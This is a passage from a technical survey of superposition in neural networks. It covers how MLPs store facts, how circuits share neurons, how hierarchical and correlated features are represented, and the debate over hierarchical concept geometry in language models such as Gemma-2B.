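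The construction is exact when only one pair is active, but it is unusable when two pairs (i, j) and (k, l) are active together. Neurons i and k then both respond, and each also receives input from the other pair's positions. The output is a sum of six stored numbers, two with the wrong sign, and only two of the six belong to the active pairs.

To produce full answers instead of single numbers, Dugan and colleagues compute a short code for each answer and expand it with a random matrix. For M well-separated answers, the code only needs to be about log M long. Storing N facts then takes on the order of N log M parameters, which matches the information-theoretic limit if each parameter has a constant number of bits.

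In a real transformer, the input to the MLP rarely represents one subject alone. Attention usually mixes in small amounts of other tokens, so the subjects are only approximately exclusive. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of this mixing the memory can tolerate by measuring the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. An MLP stores all its facts once every margin is positive, but in the experiments the surrounding transformer could use the facts reliably only when the margins were clearly above zero.

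For random directions, they construct an MLP with a margin of at least

1 − C√(F log F/(md)),

where F is the number of facts, m is the number of neurons, d is the number of input dimensions and C is a constant. Order F log F parameters are therefore enough to keep the margin above a fixed value such as 1/2. Tolerating a bounded amount of noise costs only a constant factor, but the noise in their experiments grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. The result also counts parameters as real numbers, and limiting their precision adds another logarithmic factor to the number of bits.

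To store the same number of facts, the best construction of Garcia and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than that of Nichani and colleagues. It still needs about 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent, so trained MLPs store facts more efficiently than any of these constructions.

### Circuits that run one at a time

A circuit is a small network within a larger one that carries out a particular task, often over several layers. Circuits can also share neurons, and they are exclusive when only one of them runs on any given input.

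In the 2024 post *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel extend the idea behind the random-subset construction from ANDs to whole circuits. They combine T circuits with n parameters each into one large network, in which at most k circuits run at a time. This network needs on the order of kTn parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

Exclusivity removes only one of two kinds of interference, the kind that occurs when two circuits run at once and share a neuron. The shared neuron receives conflicting inputs, so the large network has to copy each circuit neuron onto several of its own neurons and average the copies. If only one circuit ran at a time, a single copy would be enough.

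The other kind of interference occurs because the circuits' directions overlap, so activity from a running circuit leaks into the weights of idle circuits that use the same neurons. These weights are always present, so the noise grows with the total number of circuits even when only one is running. This is the largest source of error in Apollo Research's construction. Exclusivity therefore saves a factor of k, but the large network still needs about as many parameters as all its circuits combined.

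Linsefors and Bushnaq found that the earlier post had miscalculated how errors spread through several layers. Their corrected construction puts T circuits of width d, at most z of which run at once, into a network of width D. They require that idle circuits ignore small amounts of noise, which prevents most of it from spreading.

The table applies their error formulas to 2,500 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, with all hidden constants set to one. The circuits have 10,000 neurons per layer in total, ten times as many as the network.

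| Layer | Typical error in a running circuit | One circuit running | Four circuits running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | √((z − 1)d/D) | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2 | √(zTd²/D²) | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | √(4zTd²/D²) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When only one circuit is running, the first layer is exact, as it is for group-aware neurons. But the circuit's activity also leaks into idle circuits that share its neurons, and some of it returns as noise in the second layer. This noise builds up from layer to layer, so an experiment with a single layer of exclusive circuits would miss the main source of error.

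If the error only has to be small on a typical input, the number of circuits can be at most of order D²/(zd²). Requiring a small error on every input lowers this limit to about D²/(z²d²), up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed width, making the circuits exclusive therefore raises the limit by a factor of z in the first case and z² in the second. In both cases, the limit still grows with the square of the width.

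To limit the noise, each circuit must use only a small fraction of the network's neurons. In the additive name network, by contrast, each name connects to half of the neurons. With a million people, each neuron adds a million names, so a random error of δ on every name would become an error of about 1,000δ. Such dense sharing is practical only when the inputs have almost no noise.

Linsefors saw a similar difference in preliminary experiments with small trained networks. In networks with one computational layer, the circuits did not connect sparsely to the neurons, but they did when Linsefors added noise to the inputs to imitate the effect of earlier layers.

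Copying a circuit's neurons protects against the largest errors. Linsefors and Bushnaq copy each circuit neuron S times and allow any two circuit neurons to share at most one network neuron. Each running circuit can then disturb at most one of a neuron's S copies, so z running circuits can disturb up to z of them. Exclusive circuits need fewer copies because only one runs at a time.

The rule about sharing also limits the number of copies, to at most five for the network in the table. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post with a hand-coded version of the construction, spreads the signal for an active circuit over six pairs of neurons. At that network's size, the post's method of assigning neurons couldn't add more pairs without breaking the rule.

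Neither of the two theoretical posts covers circuits that form several exclusive groups, such as one group for a text's language and another for its topic. Bushnaq and Mendel acknowledge that correlations between circuits might change the best design. Going by how group-aware neurons work, circuits from the same group could share neurons more freely than circuits from different groups, but idle circuits would still add noise.

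## Parent and child features

When only a few features are active, a parent-child hierarchy rules out far more combinations of active features than exclusive groups do. A layer benefits from this only if its read-offs use the hierarchy.

### Counting the active sets in a tree

A complete binary tree with ten levels has 1,023 features. If exactly ten are active, the number of possible sets depends on the rules:

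| Rule for the ten active features | Possible sets | Bits to name one |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten | 3.3 × 10²³ | 78 |
| A connected subtree that includes the root | 16,796 | 14 |
| One path from the root to a leaf | 512 | 9 |

The second row assumes only the hierarchy, in which every active feature must have an active parent, all the way up to the root. The third row also assumes that siblings are exclusive. By comparison, dividing 1,000 features into ten exclusive groups only reduced the number of bits needed from 78 to 66.

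A larger tree doesn't increase the 14 bits. Each additional active feature multiplies the number of possible subtrees by less than four, however many features the tree has, so it adds less than two bits. In a binary tree of about a million features, naming ten unrestricted features takes 178 bits, but naming a connected subtree of ten still takes 14.

The saving is much smaller if any number of features can be active at once. The tree of 1,023 features then has about 2⁶⁰² allowed active sets, compared with 2¹⁰²³ without the hierarchy.

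Real features are more likely to form many separate trees than a single one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data has 128 trees of 85 features each, and every parent has four exclusive children. Each tree therefore allows 86 patterns of active features instead of 2⁸⁵, but features from different trees can still be active together.

### Recovering features with the help of the tree

Compressed sensing can convert this smaller number of sets into a smaller width. *Model-Based Compressive Sensing* (Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues, 2008) studies how to recover a signal with N entries, of which K are nonzero, from M random weighted sums of those entries. N corresponds to the number of features, K to the number of active features, and M to the width of the layer.

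Their starting point is an earlier theorem about random directions. If there are A allowed active sets of size K, a width proportional to

ln(2A) + K ln(12/δ)

is enough to preserve the squared length of every allowed signal to within a fraction δ, with high probability. Without restrictions, ln A is about K ln(N/K) + K, which gives the usual width of order K log(N/K). For connected subtrees, ln A is at most a constant multiple of K, so the logarithmic factor disappears and the width only has to be of order K.

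With ten active features and δ = 0.1, the expression is 103 if any ten of the tree's 1,023 features can be active together, and 58 if the active features must form a connected subtree. With a million features, the first value rises to 172 and the second stays at 58.

To recover the signal, Baraniuk and colleagues modify a standard algorithm called CoSaMP. Each round has four steps:

- Estimate the strength of every feature from the part of the measurements that is still unexplained.
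- Keep the features that best fit the tree structure, and add them to those kept in the previous round.
- Fit the strengths of these features by least squares, then keep only the best connected subtree of K features.
- Subtract the contribution of that subtree from the measurements and start again.

The algorithm has to search for the best subtree in every round, so it needs to know which feature is whose parent.

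The tests used signals with 1,024 entries, each built from five smooth pieces with jumps between them. A wavelet transform, which describes a signal at successively finer scales, turns each jump into a chain of large values running down a tree. The tree-based algorithm recovered the signals almost perfectly from 3K measurements, while ordinary CoSaMP needed 5K. Doubling the signal length meant that CoSaMP needed about K more measurements, but it didn't increase the number the tree-based algorithm needed. For signals that don't fit the tree at all, the guarantee requires the usual K log(N/K) measurements, and the tree-based algorithm recovers only about as much of the signal as the best subtree can capture.

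A single read-off can't do this search, and a hand derivation suggests that the hierarchy helps it much less. Suppose the parents in a two-level tree can be active in any combination. As with exclusive groups, we can pick one child under each parent. On inputs where each active parent appears with its chosen child, the pair acts as one feature whose direction is the sum of the two directions. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues applies to these pairs, so the width needed for linear read-offs still grows almost as the square of the number of active pairs. If the tree has one root and siblings are exclusive at every level, only one path can be active, so this argument doesn't apply.

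### When a parent is the sum of its children

Some parent features need no computation. If every dog in the data belongs to exactly one of ten breeds, "dog" is the sum of the ten breed features. Its read-off is the sum of their read-offs, so the layer needs neither a neuron nor a separate direction for it. The errors also add up, so if each breed read-off is accurate to 0.01, the parent read-off is accurate only to 0.1.

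The child features must be exclusive and exhaustive for their sum to equal the parent feature. If a dog belongs to no listed breed, the sum is 0 unless the layer also represents "other dog". If a crossbred dog activates two breeds, the sum is 2. One neuron can correct this double counting by computing ReLU(sum − 1), which the read-off then subtracts from the sum.

In a binary tree of 1,023 features with exclusive and exhaustive children, each of the 511 parents is a sum of some of the 512 leaves. But if each parent has 100 children, parents make up only about 1 per cent of the features, so leaving out their directions only slightly reduces the number of directions.

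The AND of a parent and its own child is also trivial, because it equals the child. But most pairs of features are neither parent and child nor siblings. With 100 parents and 100 exclusive children each, there are about 51 million pairs, of which 10,000 are a parent and its child and 495,000 are siblings, whose AND is always false. If any combination of parents can be active, the other 99 per cent of pairs still need computing, and the lower bound on parameters falls by only about 0.01 bits per output for short lists.

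### Sharing directions between the children of different parents

Children of different parents can use the same directions if the layer also represents the parent. Suppose a layer must identify which of 100 novels a passage comes from, and which of that novel's 100 chapters. "The passage is from *Moby-Dick*" is a parent feature, and "the passage is from chapter 7 of *Moby-Dick*" is one of its children. There are 100 parents and 10,000 children.

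All 10,100 features fit into 200 dimensions. One dimension represents each novel, and one represents each chapter number, or slot, which all the novels share. Chapter 7 of *Moby-Dick* activates the *Moby-Dick* dimension and the slot for 7. Its read-off is

ReLU(parent + slot − 1).

The reading is 1 for the right chapter of the right novel and 0 if only the novel or only the chapter number matches. The parent feature can also be active without a child feature, as when a passage is recognisably from *Moby-Dick* but its chapter is unclear.

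If only one novel is active at a time, the 10,000 chapters form one large exclusive group. Representing them as opposite pairs would take 5,000 dimensions. Placing them on a circle would take only two, but would multiply noise by about five million. The slot code uses 200 dimensions and multiplies independent noise in the activations by only √2, because each read-off adds two numbers.

The same method works for deeper trees. If each node has ten children, four levels give 10,000 leaves. With ten shared slots per level, the whole tree takes 40 dimensions. Reading off a leaf means adding four activations and subtracting 3, which doubles the noise.

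The threshold is essential because a linear read-off, even with a constant added, can't detect a single combination of novel and chapter number without error. Take novels A and B, each with chapters 1 and 2. The read-off's outputs for A1 and B2 must have the same sum as its outputs for A2 and B1. To detect only A1, the first sum should be 1 and the second 0, so the read-off must be wrong by at least 1/4 on at least one of the four combinations.

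The slot code fails when two parents are active. Suppose an essay compares chapter 7 of *Moby-Dick* with chapter 30 of *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Both novels and both slots are then active, so four chapters read as active, and two of them are wrong (chapter 30 of *Moby-Dick* and chapter 7 of *The Count of Monte Cristo*). If ten novels are active with a different chapter each, 100 chapters read as active and 90 of them are wrong.

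An essay about the two crossed chapters would produce identical activations, so the layer has lost the information about which chapter belongs to which novel, and no better read-off can recover it.

If both novels are active with chapter 7, it is clear which chapter belongs to which novel, but the shared slot has the value 2. The read-off for chapter 7 of every other novel is then ReLU(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, so 98 chapters are wrongly read as active. Capping each slot at 1 prevents this error.

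A layer could avoid false pairings with two copies of the code, one for each novel. This takes 400 dimensions, and the network has to keep track of which novel is in which copy. Alternatively, the layer could give every feature its own random direction. For two active parents with one child each, Garg and colleagues' formula gives about 2,450 dimensions for linear read-offs with an error of up to 1/2. This is far fewer than 10,100, but about 12 times as many as the slot code uses.

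### Composition and superposition

Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023) describes the general trade-off behind this example. It compares several ways for on-or-off neurons to represent coloured shapes, using examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe.

A local code needs one neuron for every combination of colour and shape, but it can represent any set of objects, such as a red circle together with a blue square. A later neuron can respond to any chosen set of combinations, for example black circles and white triangles but not white circles or black triangles.

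A compositional code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape. It needs fewer neurons than a code with one for each combination, but a red circle with a blue square activates the same neurons as a blue circle with a red square. Similarly, the slot code can't distinguish two novels, each paired with a chapter, from the same novels with the chapters swapped.

A dense code gives each combination of colour and shape its own pattern across all the neurons, so four neurons can distinguish 16 objects. But it can't represent two objects at once, and a linear readout generally can't pick out a single colour or shape.

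Olah explains the trade-off between composition and superposition by counting activation patterns. A layer of m on-or-off neurons has 2^m possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2^n patterns, so the layer can represent at most m such features. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the layer can represent about 2^m of them, although reading them requires a nonlinear step. Using more patterns for combinations of features therefore leaves fewer for additional features.

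Most real features fall between these extremes. Only a few are active at once, and many exclude each other, so some combinations of features never occur. A network can use these "holes" to store more features. In a hierarchy, every combination that includes a child without its parent is a hole.

If at most one novel and one chapter are active, the 100 novels allow 10,101 active sets. Fourteen on-or-off neurons could give each set its own pattern. The slot code uses 200 dimensions, but its features are simple to read off, and a later layer can use "chapter 7" regardless of the novel. The local code uses 10,100 neurons, one per feature, and can represent any combination of chapters.

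Olah also points out that a researcher could fit a read-off for "red" to the local code, even though the code arguably has no feature for red. Similarly, a good read-off for "dog" doesn't show that the network represents "dog" separately from the breeds.

### Interference between a parent and its child

A parent feature is active whenever its child is, so any overlap between their directions affects every occurrence of the child. Suppose "dog" is active on 1 per cent of inputs and its direction overlaps with that of "terrier". If the two features were independent, "dog" would interfere with only 1 in 100 occurrences of "terrier", but because "dog" is the parent, it interferes with all of them.

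An arrangement that works well for exclusive features can be the worst one for a parent and child feature. If a layer represented "dog" and "terrier" as opposite directions, they would cancel whenever a terrier appeared, because both features would be active.

Positive overlap does less harm. A threshold separates active from inactive cases if the lowest reading when the feature is active is above the highest reading when it is inactive. The table shows the gap between these two readings for a pair of features that each contribute 0.3 or −0.3 to the other's reading:

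| Relation between the two features | Gap with overlap 0.3 | Gap with overlap −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Can combine freely | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Exclusive | 0.7 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 1 | 0.7 |

Positive overlap raises the child's reading to 1.3 when the child is active and to 0.3 when only the parent is active. The gap is still 1, so moving the threshold to 0.8 compensates for the overlap. Negative overlap lowers the child's reading to 0.7 when the child is active but leaves it at 0 when neither feature is active, so no threshold can restore the full gap.

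If siblings can occur together, several children may also interfere with their parent. Four active children that each contribute −0.3 reduce the parent's reading from 1 to −0.2, so the parent appears absent even though four active children are stronger evidence for it than one.

Linear read-offs have no threshold to adjust, so the child's reading is accurate only if the parent's direction contributes almost nothing to it. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have almost the same direction and still be read accurately if their read-offs use suitable weights. But if the directions and the read-off weights all have lengths close to 1, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

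### Hierarchies in language models

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, report a geometry in which a parent feature doesn't interfere with what distinguishes its children. They study the last step of a language model, which produces the next token. The model has a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and assigns higher probability to tokens whose unembeddings better match the final activations.

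They define the vector for a concept by its effect on the model's choice of word. Adding the "animal" vector to the activations should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of a mammal word relative to a bird word. Every animal word must therefore have the same reading along the "animal" vector, and every other word must have a reading of zero.

The vector for "animal" is therefore perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Moving from "animal" to "mammal" makes the concept more specific without making it any more or less about animals. In the standard model of superposition, an input with a mammal activates both an "animal" and a "mammal" direction. If Park and colleagues' "mammal" vector corresponds to the sum of these two directions, then subtracting the "animal" vector leaves the separate "mammal" direction, which by the theorem is perpendicular to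 the "animal" direction.

Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B and found largely similar results for Meta's LLaMA-3-8B. They took concepts from the WordNet database and kept those with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts. They centred the unembeddings and rescaled them to vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. For each concept, they then looked for a vector along which its words had similar, clearly nonzero readings.

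The vectors generalised to new words. When Park and colleagues fitted them to 70 per cent of a concept's words, the remaining words had readings close to 1 and random words close to 0. Shuffling the unembeddings among the words removed this effect.

They also calculated how adding the vector for a contrast between two parents would change the log-odds between pairs of words:

| Added contrast | Mean change between the parents' words | Contrast between children | Mean change between the children's words |
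|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

On average, the children's odds barely change, but the changes for individual pairs of child words have standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.5, so many pairs shift. The changes follow directly from the unembeddings and are the same for every input text. They therefore measure the geometry of the last step and don't show how the model uses the hierarchy in earlier layers.

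The main test measured the angle between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. The theorem predicts that these are perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy.

### How much of the geometry comes from the method

A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, argues that this result would appear almost anywhere. Using the same code, the post found similar right angles for emotions, including between "joy" and "sadness", which one might expect to point in opposite directions. It also found them for meaningless categories of random objects, and even when random unembeddings replaced the model's trained ones.

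Two effects could explain this. Random directions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening also tends to make the word vectors perpendicular to each other.

The post illustrates the second effect with six tokens in six dimensions, which whitening can make exactly perpendicular. Three of the tokens form an invented parent category, and one of those three is a child category by itself. The post represents the parent by the sum of its three token vectors, but the theorem doesn't hold for that sum. Park and colleagues' scaling requires the average instead, which is exactly perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors. With that correction, the example supports the post's argument, because the categories are arbitrary.

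In a reply, Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to new controls in the second version. One control replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept, which gave a cosine far from 0.

This control isn't very informative, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. If the child vector c and the random parent vector r are perpendicular, the difference c − r can't be perpendicular to r, because it contains −r. If c and r have equal length, the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71, whatever the concepts mean.

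The other control shuffled the unembeddings. The cosine still stayed near 0 when the parent's words included all of the child's, so this inclusion can produce the effect. Park and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from a separately chosen 70 per cent of its words. The cosine then remained near 0 for the real unembeddings but moved to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

A hand calculation reproduces the figure for shuffled words. If all word vectors are perpendicular and each concept is the average of its sampled words, the expected cosine is about −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.16 when it has four times as many. The real unembeddings don't show this shift, probably because words for related things share a component that remains after sampling. This is evidence of semantic structure, though any category whose words share a component might give the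 same result.

Sibling concepts, such as "mammal" and "bird", provide clearer evidence. Park and colleagues found that such related concepts had similar vectors, and that the similarity disappeared when they shuffled the unembeddings. The siblings seem to share something like an "animal" component. That similarity may make parents and children hard to separate with sparse autoencoders, which sometimes absorb a parent into its children.

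Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the structure. They repeated the angle test on Gemma-2B and found that parents were nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular to the parent-to-child differences. They then built word vectors from a model whose only assumption is that two words appear near each other less often the further apart they are in WordNet. These vectors gave almost the same result.

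Their model also predicts the order in which distinctions appear. For a small tree of organisms, all the words share the first component. The strongest remaining component separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart proved this coarse-to-fine order for idealised binary trees and found a similar pattern in Gemma across many parts of WordNet. The geometry can therefore arise without a special mechanism for hierarchies, although a network could still use the geometry.

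Other work offers evidence that doesn't rely on right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts which concepts are kinds of others from how strongly they project onto attribute directions. Its best F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false relations, was 77.1 out of 100, for LLaMA on WordNet's animals. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study earlier layers and multi-token names, such as Babe Ruth as a baseball player, neither of which Park and colleagues' method covers. According to Nava and Wyart, this study found that a linear transformation of a model's internal activations can predict a parent's representation from its child's.

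These results suggest that language models represent hierarchies in a form that linear methods can recover, but they don't show that the models use hierarchies to save dimensions. Gemma-2B has 2,048 dimensions, which is enough to represent all 593 noun concepts without overlap. Park and colleagues also didn't test whether children of different parents share directions, as they do in the slot code.

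## Co-occurring clusters: where interference concentrates and where it helps

When features tend to occur together, inputs with many active features become far more common, even though the average number of active features stays the same. These inputs have the most interference. Overlap within a cluster can also help a network reconstruct its inputs, because each active feature is evidence that the others are active, but it makes the network worse at reconstructing unusual combinations, which some computations depend on.

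### The same average with a longer tail

If 1,000 features are each active on 1 per cent of inputs, ten are active on average, regardless of how they depend on one another. If they are independent, 30 or more are active on about one input in five million. If they instead form 100 independent clusters of ten, and the members of each cluster always switch on together, 30 or more are active whenever at least three clusters are active at once. This happens on about 8 per cent of inputs. No features are active on 37 per cent of inputs.

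All-or-nothing clusters are an extreme case, since ten yes-or-no features that always agree are effectively one feature. In a looser version, each cluster has a topic that comes up on 2 per cent of inputs, and when it does, each member is active with probability 1/2. Every feature is still active on 1 per cent of inputs, any combination can occur, and the correlation within a cluster is about 0.5. Thirty or more features are active at once on about 1.4 per cent of inputs, still tens of thousands of times the rate for independent features.

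This is another case of weak correlations adding up, because even with all-or-nothing clusters the average correlation over all pairs is only 0.009.

A theorem with a sparsity limit gives no guarantee for inputs above the limit, so the limit has to be high enough to cover nearly all of the data. To cover all but one input in a million, it has to be 28 for the independent features and 80 for the all-or-nothing clusters.

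### What a higher limit costs

For linear read-offs that must work on every active set, the width in Garg and colleagues' formula grows with the square of the limit, so raising the limit from 28 to 80 makes the layer about eight times as wide. Their lower bound, where it applies, grows nearly as fast.

The cost is much smaller if the guarantee may fail occasionally. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers one fixed active set of s features and draws the directions at random. Without noise, all m readings are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if the width is at least

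(2s/ε²) · ln(2m/δ),

which grows only in proportion to s. The interference from s random directions has random signs, so most of it cancels and its typical size is √(s/d). A guarantee for every active set also has to cover the rare sets whose interference all has the same sign.

The table compares the two formulas for a million features and an error of up to 1/2, with δ = 0.01 for the fixed set.

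| Features active at once | Width for every active set | Width for one fixed active set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,700 | 1,500 |
| 28 | 178,000 | 4,300 |
| 80 | 1.45 million | 12,200 |

At 80 active features, the formula for every active set asks for more than one dimension per feature, so superposition saves nothing.

Vompa's bound applies to each active set separately, so as long as no more than s features are active, at most 1 per cent of inputs fail on average over random draws of the directions, however the features are correlated. Correlation changes how the failures are distributed. Independent features rarely produce the same active set twice, so failures are scattered. Because a cluster produces the same few sets repeatedly, an unlucky draw can make the readings wrong on every input of one kind, such as reports of football matches.

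In Adler and Shavit's construction, inputs with many active features require a far larger network. To handle v active features, it uses pairs of copies of the network and sends each input feature to a random copy in every pair. An extra mechanism zeroes the outputs of any copy that receives too many active features. The network computes the AND of two active features correctly if some copy receives both of them and none of the other v − 2. This happens in any given pair with probability 1/2^(v−1), so the number of copies has to grow as v · 2^v · log m. Going from 10 to 30 active features multiplies this factor by about three million. Adler and Shavit note that their method still computes in superposition only while v is at most of order log m′, where m′ is the number of outputs.

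The exponential growth comes from this one construction, and nobody has proved it necessary. The lower bound in the same paper uses only inputs with two active features, so it gives no reason to expect a doubling with each additional active feature. In the random-subset layer of Hänni and colleagues, the error bounds grow only as s² or s³.

*The Ball and the Box* gives the width a layer with random directions needs to supply all pairwise ANDs when the active set is also random. For ten active features out of a million, its first-order formulas give about 1,400 to 2,600 dimensions, depending on how errors are counted and whether the bias is optimal. For thirty, they give about 5,100 to 8,300, so tripling the number of active features slightly more than triples the width. These widths don't include the separate read-off for each AND. A network that has to write all the answers back into a narrow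 layer, as in Adler and Shavit, might need more dimensions.

### Which inputs produce the false readings

With random directions, the mean squared interference on an inactive feature is the number of active features divided by the width. Its average over all inputs is therefore the same whether features are clustered or independent. Clustering makes a difference once a threshold is used to convert each reading into a yes-or-no decision.

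Suppose the 1,000 features have random directions in 500 dimensions, and a feature counts as active if its reading exceeds 1/2. When ten features are active, a hand calculation that treats interference as normally distributed predicts 0.2 inactive features to be misread as active, on average. With thirty active, the average rises to about 20, roughly 100 times as many.

Independent features produce about 0.5 false readings per input on average, and all-or-nothing clusters produce about 3.2. More than 60 per cent of the false readings for clusters come from the 8 per cent of inputs on which three or more clusters are active.

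Clusters also increase the number of other features that are active when a given feature is active. With independent features, that number is ten on average. With all-or-nothing clusters, it is 19, nine from the feature's own cluster and about ten from elsewhere.

A designer who knows the clusters can choose directions that give less error than random ones. In Shi and colleagues' formula for the average error of a linear read-off, each pair of interfering features contributes the product of their overlaps, weighted by how strongly the two vary together. Features that tend to occur together therefore cause less error if their overlaps have opposite signs. In the earlier example, where B and C always occur together and each adds 0.1 to the reading of A, the average squared error is 0.004. If C subtracts 0.1 instead, the two cancel every time and the error is zero.

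### Where small networks put correlated features

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that always switch on together but have independent random strengths between 0 and 1. How the networks represented these features depended on how many hidden dimensions they had.

With two sets of two features in two dimensions, the features in each set ended up at right angles to each other. The four directions form a cross, with features from different sets opposite each other. If each set is active on a tenth of the inputs, opposite features are active together on 1 input in 100, and a hand calculation gives a total squared error of about 0.0067. If features from the same set were opposite each other, they would partly cancel every time the set was active, and the error would be ten times as large.

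Three pairs of features don't fit on a cross, so the networks arranged the six arrows as a hexagon with each pair side by side, which made the interference within each pair positive. Elhage and colleagues note that these networks don't arrange six independent features this way.

With even less room per active feature, the members of a set merged. The researchers kept three pairs in two dimensions and made the features more and more frequent:

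| How often each feature is active | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to about 5 per cent | Hexagon, no pairs merged |
| About 5 to 15 per cent | One pair merged |
| About 15 to 20 per cent | Two pairs merged |
| About 25 to 50 per cent | All three pairs merged |
| Above about 50 per cent | Same solution as principal component analysis |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most and discards the rest. For a pair of features, a and b, that are always active together, the leading direction is their sum, and PCA discards their difference. When the features are rare, the difference contains only about an eighth of the pair's variance, so the network loses little by dropping it, although only the difference distinguishes a from b.

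Elhage and colleagues also trained a larger network to represent two sets of ten features in ten dimensions. The directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and almost all the overlap was between the sets. An input that activates only one set therefore causes almost no interference, even though the layer represents twice as many features as it has dimensions. They suggest that methods like PCA, which don't generally work in superposition, might be safe to use on data that activates only one set. The arrangement doesn't prevent interference when both sets are active, so with 100 clusters it would help least on the inputs that activate the most clusters.

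### How overlap can help

Interference, treated so far only as an error to avoid, can also be useful. In an example with three features, every dog in the data is either a poodle or a terrier, never both. The arrows for "poodle" and "terrier" are 120 degrees apart in a plane, with "dog" halfway between them, and all three have a length of √(2/3), about 0.82. Each feature contributes 2/3 to its own reading. "Dog" and either breed add 1/3 to each other's readings, and the two breeds subtract 1/3 from each other's.

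When the animal is a poodle, the readings are:

- "dog": 2/3 from itself and 1/3 from "poodle", which makes 1
- "poodle": 2/3 from itself and 1/3 from "dog", which makes 1
- "terrier": 1/3 from "dog" minus 1/3 from "poodle", which makes 0

All three readouts are exact without a bias or threshold, although no two arrows are perpendicular. Each feature contributes too little to its own readout, and its overlap with the feature that occurs alongside it adds the rest. But if the data contain a dog of unknown breed, the readout is 2/3 for "dog" and 1/3 for each breed.

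Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference and describe when it works. A network with linear read-offs learns to project its inputs onto their leading principal components. If the inputs vary along no more directions than the layer has dimensions, as in the dog example, the reconstruction is exact and the interference on each feature equals the missing part of its signal. If they also vary slightly in other directions, a small error remains, which a ReLU with a negative bias can partly remove.

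They also show that constructive interference needs smaller weights. When a network relies on the ReLU to filter out interference, each arrow needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In a projection, the squared lengths add up to the number of dimensions. In the dog example, three features each have a squared length of 2/3, for a total of 2. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with a projection. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises the sum of squared weights, therefore pushes networks towards constructive interference.

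### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial features representing months. For each sample, they picked a point on a circle and made the features near it more likely to activate, so neighbouring months often occurred together. They trained networks of different widths, with and without a ReLU.

With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle as the linear one. With six to ten dimensions, it used opposite pairs instead, which need at least six dimensions to fit. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

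A short derivation gives the weights for the linear network in two dimensions. January's reading gives a weight of 1/6 to January, 0.14 each to December and February, and -1/6 to July. The two neighbours together have more weight than January, so the reading is closer to an estimate of the season than a detector for one month. It is accurate only to the extent that neighbouring months occur together.

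### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

In their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network on about 1.6 million records, each showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a 20-line block of Wikipedia text from the WikiText-103 collection. The 10,000 words exclude very frequent ones such as prepositions. The network compresses each record into a layer of 200 to 1,000 dimensions and reconstructs it with the same weights, a bias and a ReLU.

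At a width of 200, words with related meanings had similar directions and formed visible clusters, such as sports, verbs and proper names. The clusters weakened as the width increased to 800 and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weights. Similar clusters appeared with text from another collection, and in a small transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far.

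The readings for some words depended heavily on which other words were present. "Christmas" on its own gave a reading of 0.2 instead of the correct 1. In real samples, words such as "December" raised it, and interference improved the reading in 81 per cent of the samples that contained "Christmas". "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members gave readings close to zero on their own, yet the network explained more than half of their variance in real text. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, interference from words like "barometric" improved the reading every time.

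The ReLU is still necessary. When the related words appear without "Christmas", a negative bias pushes the reading for "Christmas" below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The same bias lowers the reading when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context. If all twelve months are present, their contributions to the "Christmas" reading nearly cancel, much as the opposite signs of B and C do above.

A linear read-off, with no threshold, explained 98 per cent of the months' variance, although none of their directions were perpendicular. Most of the vocabulary was harder to recover. In a network with 800 dimensions, only the 522 most frequent words passed a linear test that required half of the variance. Another 4,073 passed only with the nonlinear read-off, and the remaining 5,400 or so presumably failed both. Since 522 is fewer than 800, linear read-offs recovered no more words than separate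 perpendicular directions could have, and it was mostly the ReLU that allowed the network to represent more words than it had dimensions.

A sensible arrangement also does not show that the network represents each word well. Words with less than 30 per cent of their variance explained still formed clusters by meaning. At a width of 200, the network had captured the topics of rare words, placing terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology in separate groups, even though it could reconstruct many of them only partly.

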